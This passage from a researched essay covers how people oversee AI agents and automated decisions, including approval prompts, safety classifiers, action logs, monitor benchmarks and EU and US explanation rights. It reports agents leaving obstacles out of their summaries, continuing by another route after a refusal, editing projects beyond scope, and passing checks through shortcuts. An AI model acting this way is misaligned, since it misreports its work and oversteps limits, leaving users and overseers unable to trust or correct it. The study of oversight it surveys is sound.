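2. A language model receives those predictions as text, together with the user's own past answers, her age group, education and gender, and her attitudes to AI and privacy. It returns "allow" or "deny" with a confidence score.

The combined model predicted 85.1% of answers correctly. In the data, 69% of answers were grants. Out of 100 requests, a user like the average participant would want to grant about 69 and refuse 31. The model would wrongly refuse about 10 of the 69 and wrongly grant about 5 of the 31.

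Accuracy rises to 94.4% if the model answers only when its confidence score is at least 0.91, but this covers just 25.9% of requests.

| For 100 requests | Grant everything | Predict everything | Predict only when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant decides | 100 | 100 | 26 |
| The user decides | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| Mistakes by the assistant | 31 | 15 | 1 or 2 |

Neither way of using the model is very attractive. If it makes every decision, about five in 100 send data to recipients the user would have refused, and she has to look through all 100 to find them. If it decides only when confident, she still has to answer three requests out of four, and the agent keeps interrupting her, much as programming agents do when they stop for permission. The confidence score doesn't narrow her search much either, because only about 18% of the less confident predictions are wrong.

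Accuracy also varied widely between users. The model made no mistakes for 12.7% of them, but its accuracy averaged 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. These users' preferences tended to vary between areas of life. The model was right only 49% of the time for one user who readily shared data about travel and health but not about finance or shopping. For new users, with no past answers to learn from, the model scored 66.9%, slightly worse than granting everything, although one to four past tasks raised this to 77.7%.

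Even 85.1% may overstate how well the model predicts people's choices. Wu and colleagues tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, which made up less than half of what participants chose. They left out the answers in which people wanted the agent to ask again, which are presumably harder to predict.

The test also treats whatever a person answered as correct. In some tasks, the researchers included data that the agent didn't need. Participants shared this data 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary, but refused 62.5% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. A model that predicted their answers perfectly would repeat their mistakes. These results also suggest that telling the user whether a task needs an item, as the first line of the hiking assistant's scorecard does, would change many of her decisions.

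Much of what goes into a prediction is already in words, so a vendor could show the user which past answers the language model received and what the neural network recommended after comparing her with other people. She might notice an old answer that no longer applies, but she still couldn't follow how the language model weighed this information or why the network considered certain people similar to her. Wu and colleagues found that the language model usually followed the network's recommendations even when they were wrong, so it would make sense for her to check those first. The researchers describe the predictor as a proof of concept and leave the screens for correcting and revoking its decisions to future work.

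### Models of a person's values

Permission predictors estimate single answers, but other researchers have tried to model a person's priorities more broadly and to involve that person in building the model. In the WeBuildAI project (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh nonprofit that distributes donated food. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipients each got two models of their views on who should receive a donation. A computer learned one model from their choices between pairs of possible recipients, and they specified the other themselves as explicit rules. Each person then picked the model that represented them better, and the chosen models voted on where donations should go.

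Comparing two models of how she decides helps a person review them by giving her something specific to judge. If her rules favour the poorest neighbourhood but the model of her choices favours the nearest one, she learns that she either misstated her priorities or chose inconsistently. If she saw only one model, she might accept it because it sounded plausible.

A small study from July 2026 suggests that this is a real risk. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that would answer questions about household energy on their behalf:

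1. Each person completed a survey about their values, personality, home and finances, and a language model turned the answers into a short description of them.
2. In an interview, they corrected the description and added to it.
3. They answered three questions about energy policy or services and compared their answers with the agent's. If the two differed too much, Fell updated the description and tried again.
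4. Later, the person and the agent separately answered a new set of questions.

Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. On the new questions, however, agreement between people and their agents about which side to take ranged from complete to almost none. The agents' answers were more alike than the people's, and more decisive. Some people chose "neither support nor oppose", but no agent did.

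The clearest pattern concerned a proposal to slow electric car charging when little renewable power is available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the person opposed the proposal and the agent supported it. People worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents wrote about benefits to the electricity grid. The interviews hadn't covered car charging, so the descriptions contained nothing about it, and the language model apparently relied on its own tendencies instead.

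This is a problem even though the agent was personalized only through a plain-language description that its user had read and edited. The agent's choices also depended on the language model, which none of the participants could inspect. A scorecard doesn't have this gap, because a fact that isn't listed on it adds no points.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants had watched their agents improve until the answers matched, which is like judging a model on its training examples, and never saw how the agents did on the new questions. They may also have liked the agents because they had helped make them, or have mistaken general statements for personal ones, as people do with horoscopes. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. One participant had supported tying discounted energy for poorer households to the time of day they used it. After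 reading the agent's answer, which described how hard this could be for those households, the participant said it had captured "everything that I would want".

People often learn what they think by hearing an argument, so that change of mind isn't necessarily a failure. But it makes a user's approval weaker evidence that the agent predicted her view, because the agent may have changed that view. People's opinions on unfamiliar topics also shift on their own. One participant opposed discounted energy tariffs in the interview, so Fell added this to the description. By the later survey, the participant was neutral, but the agent was still opposed.

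The study had 12 participants and no comparison group, so it can't show that taking part caused their trust. They might have trusted an agent just as much if someone else had written the description. Still, their confidence didn't match the agents' later answers, which is a good reason to test such an agent on new questions and show its user the results. The user would also need to see how other people's agents answered. If her agent supports slower car charging, she may think this reflects her values, but she would probably reconsider if she learned that nearly everyone's agent gave the same answer.

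## Logs, interviews and tests of AI agents in use

An agent that runs on a large language model has no scorecard for its user to read, and it makes many more decisions than a permission assistant. To fix one bug, a programming agent may read dozens of files, edit several and run a series of commands, and any of these steps could be a mistake. Most of the evidence about how people check such agents comes from programming, because many developers use agents every day and the companies that make the agents can study the logs.

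### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, it needed the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code can also show the user a plan before it starts, and users rejected 39% of these plans.

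Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for prompts as a sign that many people click without reading. That is plausible, but the figure doesn't prove it, because a careful reader would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless. The gap between prompts and plans doesn't show that people read plans more carefully either, because a plan contains many steps. If a user objects to 3% of single steps, and her objections are independent, the chance that she objects to at least one step in a 16-step plan is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for a revision.

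Users' settings are better evidence that they were tired of the permission prompts. By June 2026, half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic published data in February on how users' supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. According to a summary by Blockchain News, new users let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong.

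The data fit other explanations too. Anthropic's text, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to their taste. Some of the extra interruptions may also replace refusals, because users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer refuse a bad step there and have to interrupt the agent instead. The Decoder is more sceptical in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, stressing that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

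### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic published the August figures to justify a change to its product. Since then, new sessions on most individual and team plans have run in *auto mode*, in which a classifier, a second AI model, checks the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. To compare the classifier with human review, Anthropic ran an experiment:

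1. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what.
2. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment, approving or refusing its requests.
3. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.
4. Anthropic ran its classifier on the same commands.

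The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also says how often each caught a command that the other missed, and the rest of this table follows from those figures:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Adding a human check to the classifier would have caught only 6 commands beyond the 937 that the classifier blocked. The testers caught 5% of the commands it let through, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

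The testers also became less likely to stop dangerous commands as a session went on, catching about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The experiment probably understates how well people do on their own projects, since the testers had nothing to lose. It also counts only requests that were wrongly approved, so a tester who refused every request would have scored 100% while getting no work done. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports how often the classifier wrongly refused. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff.

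In the same article, Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than an employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as risky but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows for certain how much she meant to allow, and people who are paying attention seem to judge this better than the classifier. Anthropic said at the time that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in August it still recommended that users check changes to such systems themselves.

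Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

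Even if the classifier protects the user better, it is another black box that decides for her. She now has two systems to check, and she doesn't see most of what the second one does.

### What developers check, and why they stop

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company. The developers supervised their agents at four stages: setting limits in advance, working out a plan with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. They put real effort into the plan and the final review but rarely watched the agent run, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

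Reviewing the result was harder than it sounds. The developers found the agent's code slower to read than their own, and after each correction they felt they had to read all of it again, since the agent might have changed something else. They had therefore found shortcuts:

- They read the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They read the test results and assumed that code which passed was correct.
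- They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd.
- In an unfamiliar programming language or library, they trusted the agent.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as sensible ways to handle a job nobody could do exhaustively. Some are better than others, though. A test runs the code, so it gives some evidence about what the agent made, whereas a plan only describes what the agent was going to do. The last shortcut is the most worrying, because it removes the check where the developer is least able to notice a mistake.

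In a larger study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 74% said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand and 67% said they looked at its reasoning or logs. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default.

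The 48% is hard to reconcile with the 14% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. These were different people in different settings, but survey respondents can easily claim to read requests carefully. Respondents also seem overconfident about how well they understood their agents. Almost three quarters said they fully understood what their agents did, whereas almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described their understanding as partial or absent.

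Interviewees could see an agent's finished changes, but not always which files it had read or what other agents had done when it gave them parts of the task to work on in parallel. One said the reasoning disappeared from the screen once the final answer appeared. Another refused several of the agent's requests, after which it stopped asking and carried on. He couldn't tell whether it had found a harmless alternative, as developers of agents want, or another way to do what he had forbidden.

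An agent can also do too much while staying within its permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. No permission prompt would have caught this, because the user had already granted access.

A third of the survey's respondents had grown less careful about the agent's requests over time, and 42% sometimes skimmed or skipped its reasoning because they were short of time, tired or had too much to read. One interviewee with a three-hour deadline said he read nothing, tested the result and shipped it. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, which matters for assistants that learn permissions from a user's past answers.

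When Salerno and colleagues asked people what they wanted, the two most popular answers were a lasting log of the agent's actions (58%) and finer control over permissions (56%).

### The action record

An *action record* is a log of what an agent read, chose and did, with links to its sources. It can take over some of the work of a readable model. One of the incidents on Anthropic's list shows how. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a computation running on a shared cluster of machines. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. With some invented details, the record might look like this:

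| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Cancel my job", from the user Ana |
| Read | A list of 40 running jobs with their names and owners |
| Chose | Job 17, "anna-train-2" |
| Did | Sent a command to delete job 17 |

Ana opens the list and sees that job 17 belongs to Anna, a colleague. She finds the mistake without knowing anything about how the language model works, much as the hiking app's user found hers by reading the entry about the server.

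Ana can't tell from the record why the agent picked job 17. It may have gone by the name or taken the newest job on the list. She could ask the agent, but the reasons language models give can leave out what actually changed the answer. She hardly needs the reason to cancel the deletion, but it matters for future requests. Unlike a scorecard, which also covers requests that have not come up yet, a record covers only what has already happened. To find out whether the agent will confuse her with Anna again, Ana has to test it, and a language model may not give the same answer twice.

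A record shows that an agent opened a document, but not whether the document affected its decision. Suppose an AI agent reads 30 hotel reviews and books a hotel. The user can check that the hotel is within her budget and that the reviews exist, but she can't tell whether the agent weighed the reviews sensibly or based its choice on the first one it read.

The record is still better evidence than the agent's own account, as long as the surrounding software writes the record. That software carries out every command the model issues, so it can log each one regardless of what the model later says. Anthropic applied this principle to its classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because those might sway it toward a bad decision. When Anthropic tried adding the explanations and the results of the commands, the classifier did worse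 on cases where the agent had gone too far.

That finding is about a machine reviewer, so it doesn't establish what a person should see. Leaving out the results also has a drawback, which Anthropic acknowledges. The classifier can't determine from a command to delete "job 17" whether the agent found that number in a list or made it up. Ana needs the list to see the mistake.

### Finding the choices that matter

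The main weakness of a complete record is its length. In one collection of real programming sessions, a reviewer would have to read an average of about 54,000 tokens (word fragments) of history leading up to the user's complaint, roughly the length of a short novel. An obvious way to find the few choices in it that the user would want to know about is to use another language model.

In October 2026, Sun, Yan and colleagues built AgentMonBench, a test for such monitors (*What Did the Agent Actually Do?*). It has three parts with 100 cases each.

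In the first part, SpecGAP, the researchers delete several requirements from a detailed description of a program, 484 in all. The program still follows the deleted requirements, and the monitor has to detect that it does things the description no longer requires. One deleted rule might specify how to score unanswered questions, which can change which of two models scores higher. A user whose instructions left the scoring open would want to know how the agent had decided it.

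SilentSwap changes the program but not the description. Each of its 100 programs contains five changes that contradict the description but pass all the existing tests. For example, a program that should count only exact matches as correct might accept answers with a similar meaning. These changes directly test the developers' second shortcut, since a reviewer who relies on the test results would miss all 500 of them.

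FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The researchers cut off the record just before the objection, and a monitor has to identify the choice the user was about to complain about. In one example, the agent's clean-up would delete saved data the user wanted to keep.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether organising the record first helps. Their method uses fixed rules instead of a language model to group a session's entries into units, each made up of a request, the actions that followed and the agent's response. It then sorts the units by task. Every entry keeps a link to its place in the original. The monitor reads this organised version and makes the judgment.

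Eight models served as monitors. The table gives their average scores, calculated from the individual results, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Part | What the score measures | Original material | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Identifies the missing requirement | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| SpecGAP | Finds the relevant code | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| SilentSwap | Understands what changed | 0.41 | 0.44 |
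| SilentSwap | Finds the changed code | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| FeedbackTrace | Identifies the choice the user objected to | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| FeedbackTrace | Finds at least one piece of the evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Organising the evidence mostly helped with finding the right place. On SilentSwap, the location score rose by 0.15 and the understanding score by only 0.03. Help with location might be more useful to a person, since she can judge a choice herself once she knows where it is.

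The best monitor with organised evidence, GLM-5.3, still scored only 0.52 on identifying the choice that the user objected to. Monitors did worse on longer records. For three of the models, the share of sessions in which the monitor found any of the right evidence in the original material fell from 67% for the shortest third to 42% for the longest. Organising the evidence raised the 42% figure by about 11 points.

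These scores are not quite comparable with the classifier's 89%, because the tasks and the scoring differ. But the difference makes sense, because a command that wipes a disk is dangerous for nearly everyone, whereas whether a choice needs the user's attention depends on what she wanted. Delegated decisions about bookings, messages or personal data mostly go wrong because they don't match what the user wanted.

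FeedbackTrace may also score monitors too low or too high. It accepts only one right answer per session, so a monitor that raises a different but equally good question gets no credit. The right answers come from users' complaints, so they leave out the choices that users never notice, where a monitor would be most valuable.

Sun and colleagues also added their review method to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, for five research tasks based on real problems. In one, a check of an online service had passed only because the program reused a stored reply and never contacted the service. In another, a new method had beaten the old one after getting a larger search budget. Codex told the user about the problem in all five cases with the added review and in none without it. Five chosen cases can't show how often this would work, but they illustrate what a user misses by reading only the result.

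### What an agent leaves out of its report

Most users will read no more than the agent's closing summary, which is short, in plain language, and written by the same model that did the work.

Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, OpenAI tested how its models report obstacles. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

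OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the heading "Blocker Deception" for this behaviour. Whether the model deceives anyone in the ordinary sense makes little difference to the user. Suppose she asks an agent to add up her expenses from twelve monthly files, and the one for March is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven and reports the total. Every sentence in its summary may be true, but the total is wrong because it leaves out March. The action record includes the failed attempt to open the March file, but only as a single line, which may be hard to find among several hundred others.

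It's therefore risky to check an agent's statements only against its other statements. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study skimmed the agent's reasoning, work and closing summary, and was satisfied that "it did the right thing based on what it said". But if both the reasoning and the summary leave out the missing file, comparing them won't reveal the omission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests comparing summaries with the raw log, and giving agents impossible tasks, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether they report the failure. A vendor could automate both checks, and an ordinary user could try the second in a minute.

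### Fewer checkpoints

Mitchell and colleagues' main argument is more pessimistic than these suggestions. They think that supervising agents wears down the abilities it requires, or in their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer":

1. An agent produces more material than a person can read, and asks her to approve it piece by piece.
2. Because nearly all of it is fine, she stops paying close attention.
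3. Because the agent does the work, she gets less practice at it and becomes worse at spotting mistakes.
4. If the developer uses her approvals to train the next model, that model learns to produce whatever tired people approve.

The evidence is strongest for the second step, which fits well with the testers' decline from 17% to 5% within a session and the survey's reports of growing carelessness. The third step concerns months or years, and none of the studies of Claude Code or of the interviewed developers followed people that long. For that step, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research about other kinds of automation and on early findings about AI. The fourth step is a risk they infer from how developers train and evaluate models.

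The natural remedy is to ask people less often and about more important things. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* argues for letting the user read, edit and approve a whole plan once instead of approving dozens of actions. She can still step in later. Anthropic finds that users most want to exercise judgment over strategy. Mitchell and colleagues largely agree, and their remedies include reviewing related actions in one batch and requiring explicit confirmation before consequential steps. But they argue that better tools aren't enough without breaks, rotation and regular practice at doing the work unaided. Employers can arrange these, but people who use an agent for personal tasks such as booking holidays will not.

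Users who were asked to approve fewer actions could have a good reason to read each request. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 2 of them dangerous, and a classifier decides which ones the user sees. If it flags 0.4% of the safe actions and 89% of the dangerous ones, the user gets about six requests instead of 1,000, and about two of the six are dangerous. Whether people would read them more carefully is an open question. Claude Code mostly doesn't work this way, because after a block the agent usually looks for another route instead of asking the user.

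The direct evidence on when an agent should ask its user for approval is mixed. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the finished result, since an early mistake can spoil everything after it. This preference doesn't show how many mistakes such checks catch. Salerno and colleagues also describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some participants wrote rules in advance about which consequences they would accept, while others approved actions one by one or left them to an automated reviewer. The rules stopped fewer unwanted actions than either alternative. Participants had chosen "ask me" for most of their rules, so they still had to decide when each of those actions came up, and they approved most of the unwanted ones.

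So moving a decision earlier helps only if people make it then. Approving a plan does force a decision, but unexpected things come up during the work, and the agent has to make choices that the plan didn't cover. Developers who assume that the agent followed the plan will miss these choices. The spreadsheet agent PISTA deals with this by stopping at each choice that later steps depend on, which brings back some of the interruptions. Software could instead compare the action record with the approved plan and stop the agent only where they differ. One of the reviews that Sun and colleagues added to Codex looks for changes of this kind and checks whether they need the user's approval.

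Another way to choose checkpoints is by whether the user can undo the action. The developers in Salerno and colleagues' survey already do this to some extent. Three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and one interviewee who was wary of deletions relied on backups to make mistakes recoverable. Salerno and colleagues would like each request to state whether the user can reverse the action and how. Users often can't undo the messages an agent sends or the payments it makes, so they need a checkpoint before it acts, since a log can help only afterwards.

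A user who denies an agent permission needs a way to say how far the refusal extends. Salerno and colleagues give the example of a password file. "You may not read this file" leaves the agent free to get the password somewhere else, whereas "do nothing that requires my password" rules out the whole approach. A "deny" button doesn't distinguish between the two, and an agent that is good at finding alternatives will probably take the narrower meaning.

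## Court rulings and public systems

The best-documented disputes over automated decisions involve an organisation, such as a parole board or a lender, that made a decision about someone. They are still useful for thinking about decisions people delegate to a system, because they show what a person needs when the organisation won't help.

### Glenn Rodríguez's parole

In 2016 a New York parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. In a 2017 New York Times article, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail*, the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler attributes the denial to his high score from COMPAS, the secret risk-scoring system that a short public list of rules can match for accuracy.

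Rodríguez found that one of the inputs to his score was wrong. But the company that sells COMPAS keeps the tool's weights secret, so he couldn't show how the error had affected the score or persuade anyone to correct it. In 2017 he went before the board again with the same score, and this time he argued successfully for release in spite of it. Wexler thinks he might have gone home much earlier if he could have contested the score.

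A wrong entry is normally the best evidence a person can have, but Rodríguez could not show how the one in his case affected the result. He could have done so if the formula had been published or the system had been re-run with the corrected answer. The re-run would not have revealed the weights.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the same secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016) and allowed judges to take COMPAS scores into account at sentencing, partly because defendants could check the answers on their own forms. Rodríguez found the mistake in his form, but this didn't help him while nobody would tell him how much that answer affected his score.

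Errors like his may be common. Rudin reports that typing mistakes seem frequent in COMPAS and have sometimes determined bail decisions. If staff enter each of its roughly 130 inputs correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on a form is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

So about 73% of forms would contain a mistake. A scorecard with four entries would contain one only 4% of the time.

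The 1% rate is an assumption, and most of the errors would probably not change the decision. If one in 20 did, errors would make about 6% of decisions wrong. Each entry on a short scorecard matters more, so perhaps half of its errors would change the decision, making about 2% of decisions wrong. Under these assumptions, errors still change fewer decisions with the short scorecard.

Rudin also points out that the COMPAS score doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider the seriousness alongside the score, but she suspects that many don't know it is missing. A judge who thinks the score already reflects the brutality of a crime may not account for it separately. A list of the inputs, even without their weights, would prevent this mistake.

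### SCHUFA and the missing explanation

SCHUFA, a German company, supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in general terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

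That answer could have left OQ unable to get an explanation of the score. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. SCHUFA could reply that it hadn't made a decision, and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023), the EU's highest court, closed this gap by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low. A company in SCHUFA's position therefore owes the person an explanation. It may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires them, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented.

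An assistant can create the same kind of gap. Suppose a permission assistant refuses an app because a security company has rated it risky. The assistant's vendor may not know how the company reached that rating. If the record names the company, the user at least knows whom to ask.

### Dun & Bradstreet and the wrong explanation

The court's next major ruling on credit scores was *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, the company sent her a score and information indicating that her credit standing was very good, and said that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her.

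An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company hadn't explained enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done its duty, although it had disclosed nothing more since. CK went to court again, and this court asked an expert what the company would have to provide. The expert listed:

1. the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
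2. the formula
3. the value it had given her for each factor
4. the ranges within which different data receive the same value
5. a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers

The first four items are roughly what the hiking app's user can see in her assistant's scorecard. The fifth is a way to check the other four, because if the disclosed formula reproduces a year of real scores, the company is probably not using a different one.

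The Court of Justice didn't require that list. It held that CK could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, but the company can't refuse to explain its method because it is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to give her a counterfactual, which would tell her how far the result would have changed with different data.

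Under the judgment, she must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but an account of the procedure actually applied could hardly leave out how her data were used.

The company also can't refuse access just by calling its method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the court held that EU law rules out such a blanket exclusion.

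### Whether the court requires the basis

The ruling requires an explanation that faithfully describes what the company did, so a plausible story about creditworthiness would not be enough. However, CK is not entitled to the whole basis of the decision, since she has no general right to the formula or its weights.

CK can get the inputs separately, because the court notes that the GDPR also lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them and check that they are correct. This includes data the organisation generated itself, so she can also ask for the profile that Dun & Bradstreet prepared for the phone operator. If that profile differs from the one she received, the company has to explain why. Together, these rights would give her the record and a true account of how the company used it, which might be enough for someone in Rodríguez's position.

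It is hard to check whether the account is true. The Austrian court had warned that a right to information would be useless if companies could give false information undetected. CK noticed the problem only because the company's account pointed to the opposite result. If the company had sent an equally inaccurate account that pointed to a poor rating, she would have had no reason to doubt it. A regulator could compare the account with the model, but someone would have to suspect a problem first.

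An interpretable model would make compliance easier. The court objected to complicated formulas and exhaustive descriptions, and a four-line scorecard is neither. A company that used one could presumably comply by giving the person the scorecard with her entries filled in, so that she could redo the sum.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The commentary also advises that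 giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

The lender also has some choice about which reasons to give. The commentary accepts two ways of picking them from a scoring system. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and the other with the average for all applicants. Suppose she got 20 points for payment history and 10 for existing debts:

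| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Existing debts | 10 | 15 | 19 |

She is furthest behind on payment history (by 10 points) when compared with people who just passed, and on debts (by 9) when compared with all applicants. Both reasons would be accurate, but she might check different parts of her file depending on which one she was given.

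Neither reason would show her that the lender had counted a debt twice. She needs the Fair Credit Reporting Act to find that out. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the lender must name the agency that supplied it, and she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. As in the EU, she gets the reasons and the record under separate rules, but she doesn't get the weights.

The EU's new consumer credit rules have applied since 20 November 2026. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes the rights that Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers when a lender uses automated processing to help assess their creditworthiness. They can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. They can also give their own view, demand that a person get involved, and have both the assessment and the decision reviewed.

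According to the article, the legal scholar Łukasz Górski noticed that the GDPR right applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, whereas the directive requires only that such processing was involved. A lender therefore can't avoid the directive by having an employee approve what the software recommends.

### Article 86 after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, contains a further right to an explanation (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a *high-risk* system, which mainly means one on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit assessment. If a decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

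"Main elements" could mean the entries that most affected the decision or a general summary. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), says the information must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore predicts that the provision will have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

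The current status of the Article 86 right is unclear. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, confirms that credit assessment is among the postponed uses. The amendment didn't change Article 86, which is in another chapter, so formally the right has applied since 2 August 2026.

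But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, which Article 86 relies on. The amendment also rewrote an exemption for older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act now applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this would exempt every existing credit or hiring system until December 2027, and after that until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

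A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since its stated purpose in the amendment's preamble is to give providers more time. For now, someone refused a loan would do better to rely on the GDPR and the credit rules.

### Explanations that comply without helping

Several papers from 2026 cast doubt on whether any of these rights will help much. SmarterArticles summarises a systematic review in which Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that research meant to connect the law with explainable AI mostly fails to do so. The article also cites proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues that popular kinds of explanation can't establish an error in a person's own case. Górski argues that technical explanations amount to a "regulatory fiction".

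The criticism applies to the counterfactual that the Court of Justice suggested. If Dun & Bradstreet had truthfully told CK that she would have passed with a different address, this explanation might have satisfied the court, but it wouldn't have helped her find a mistake in her date of birth.

The word "fiction" still seems too strong. The court demanded an account of what the company did, so a surrogate or a set of SHAP values that misdescribes the model should fail the legal test. But the person who receives it can't tell that it is wrong. It would help her more if companies sent the recorded data with the explanation, without being asked, and let her request that the decision be re-run with a corrected entry.

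### Amsterdam's Smart Check

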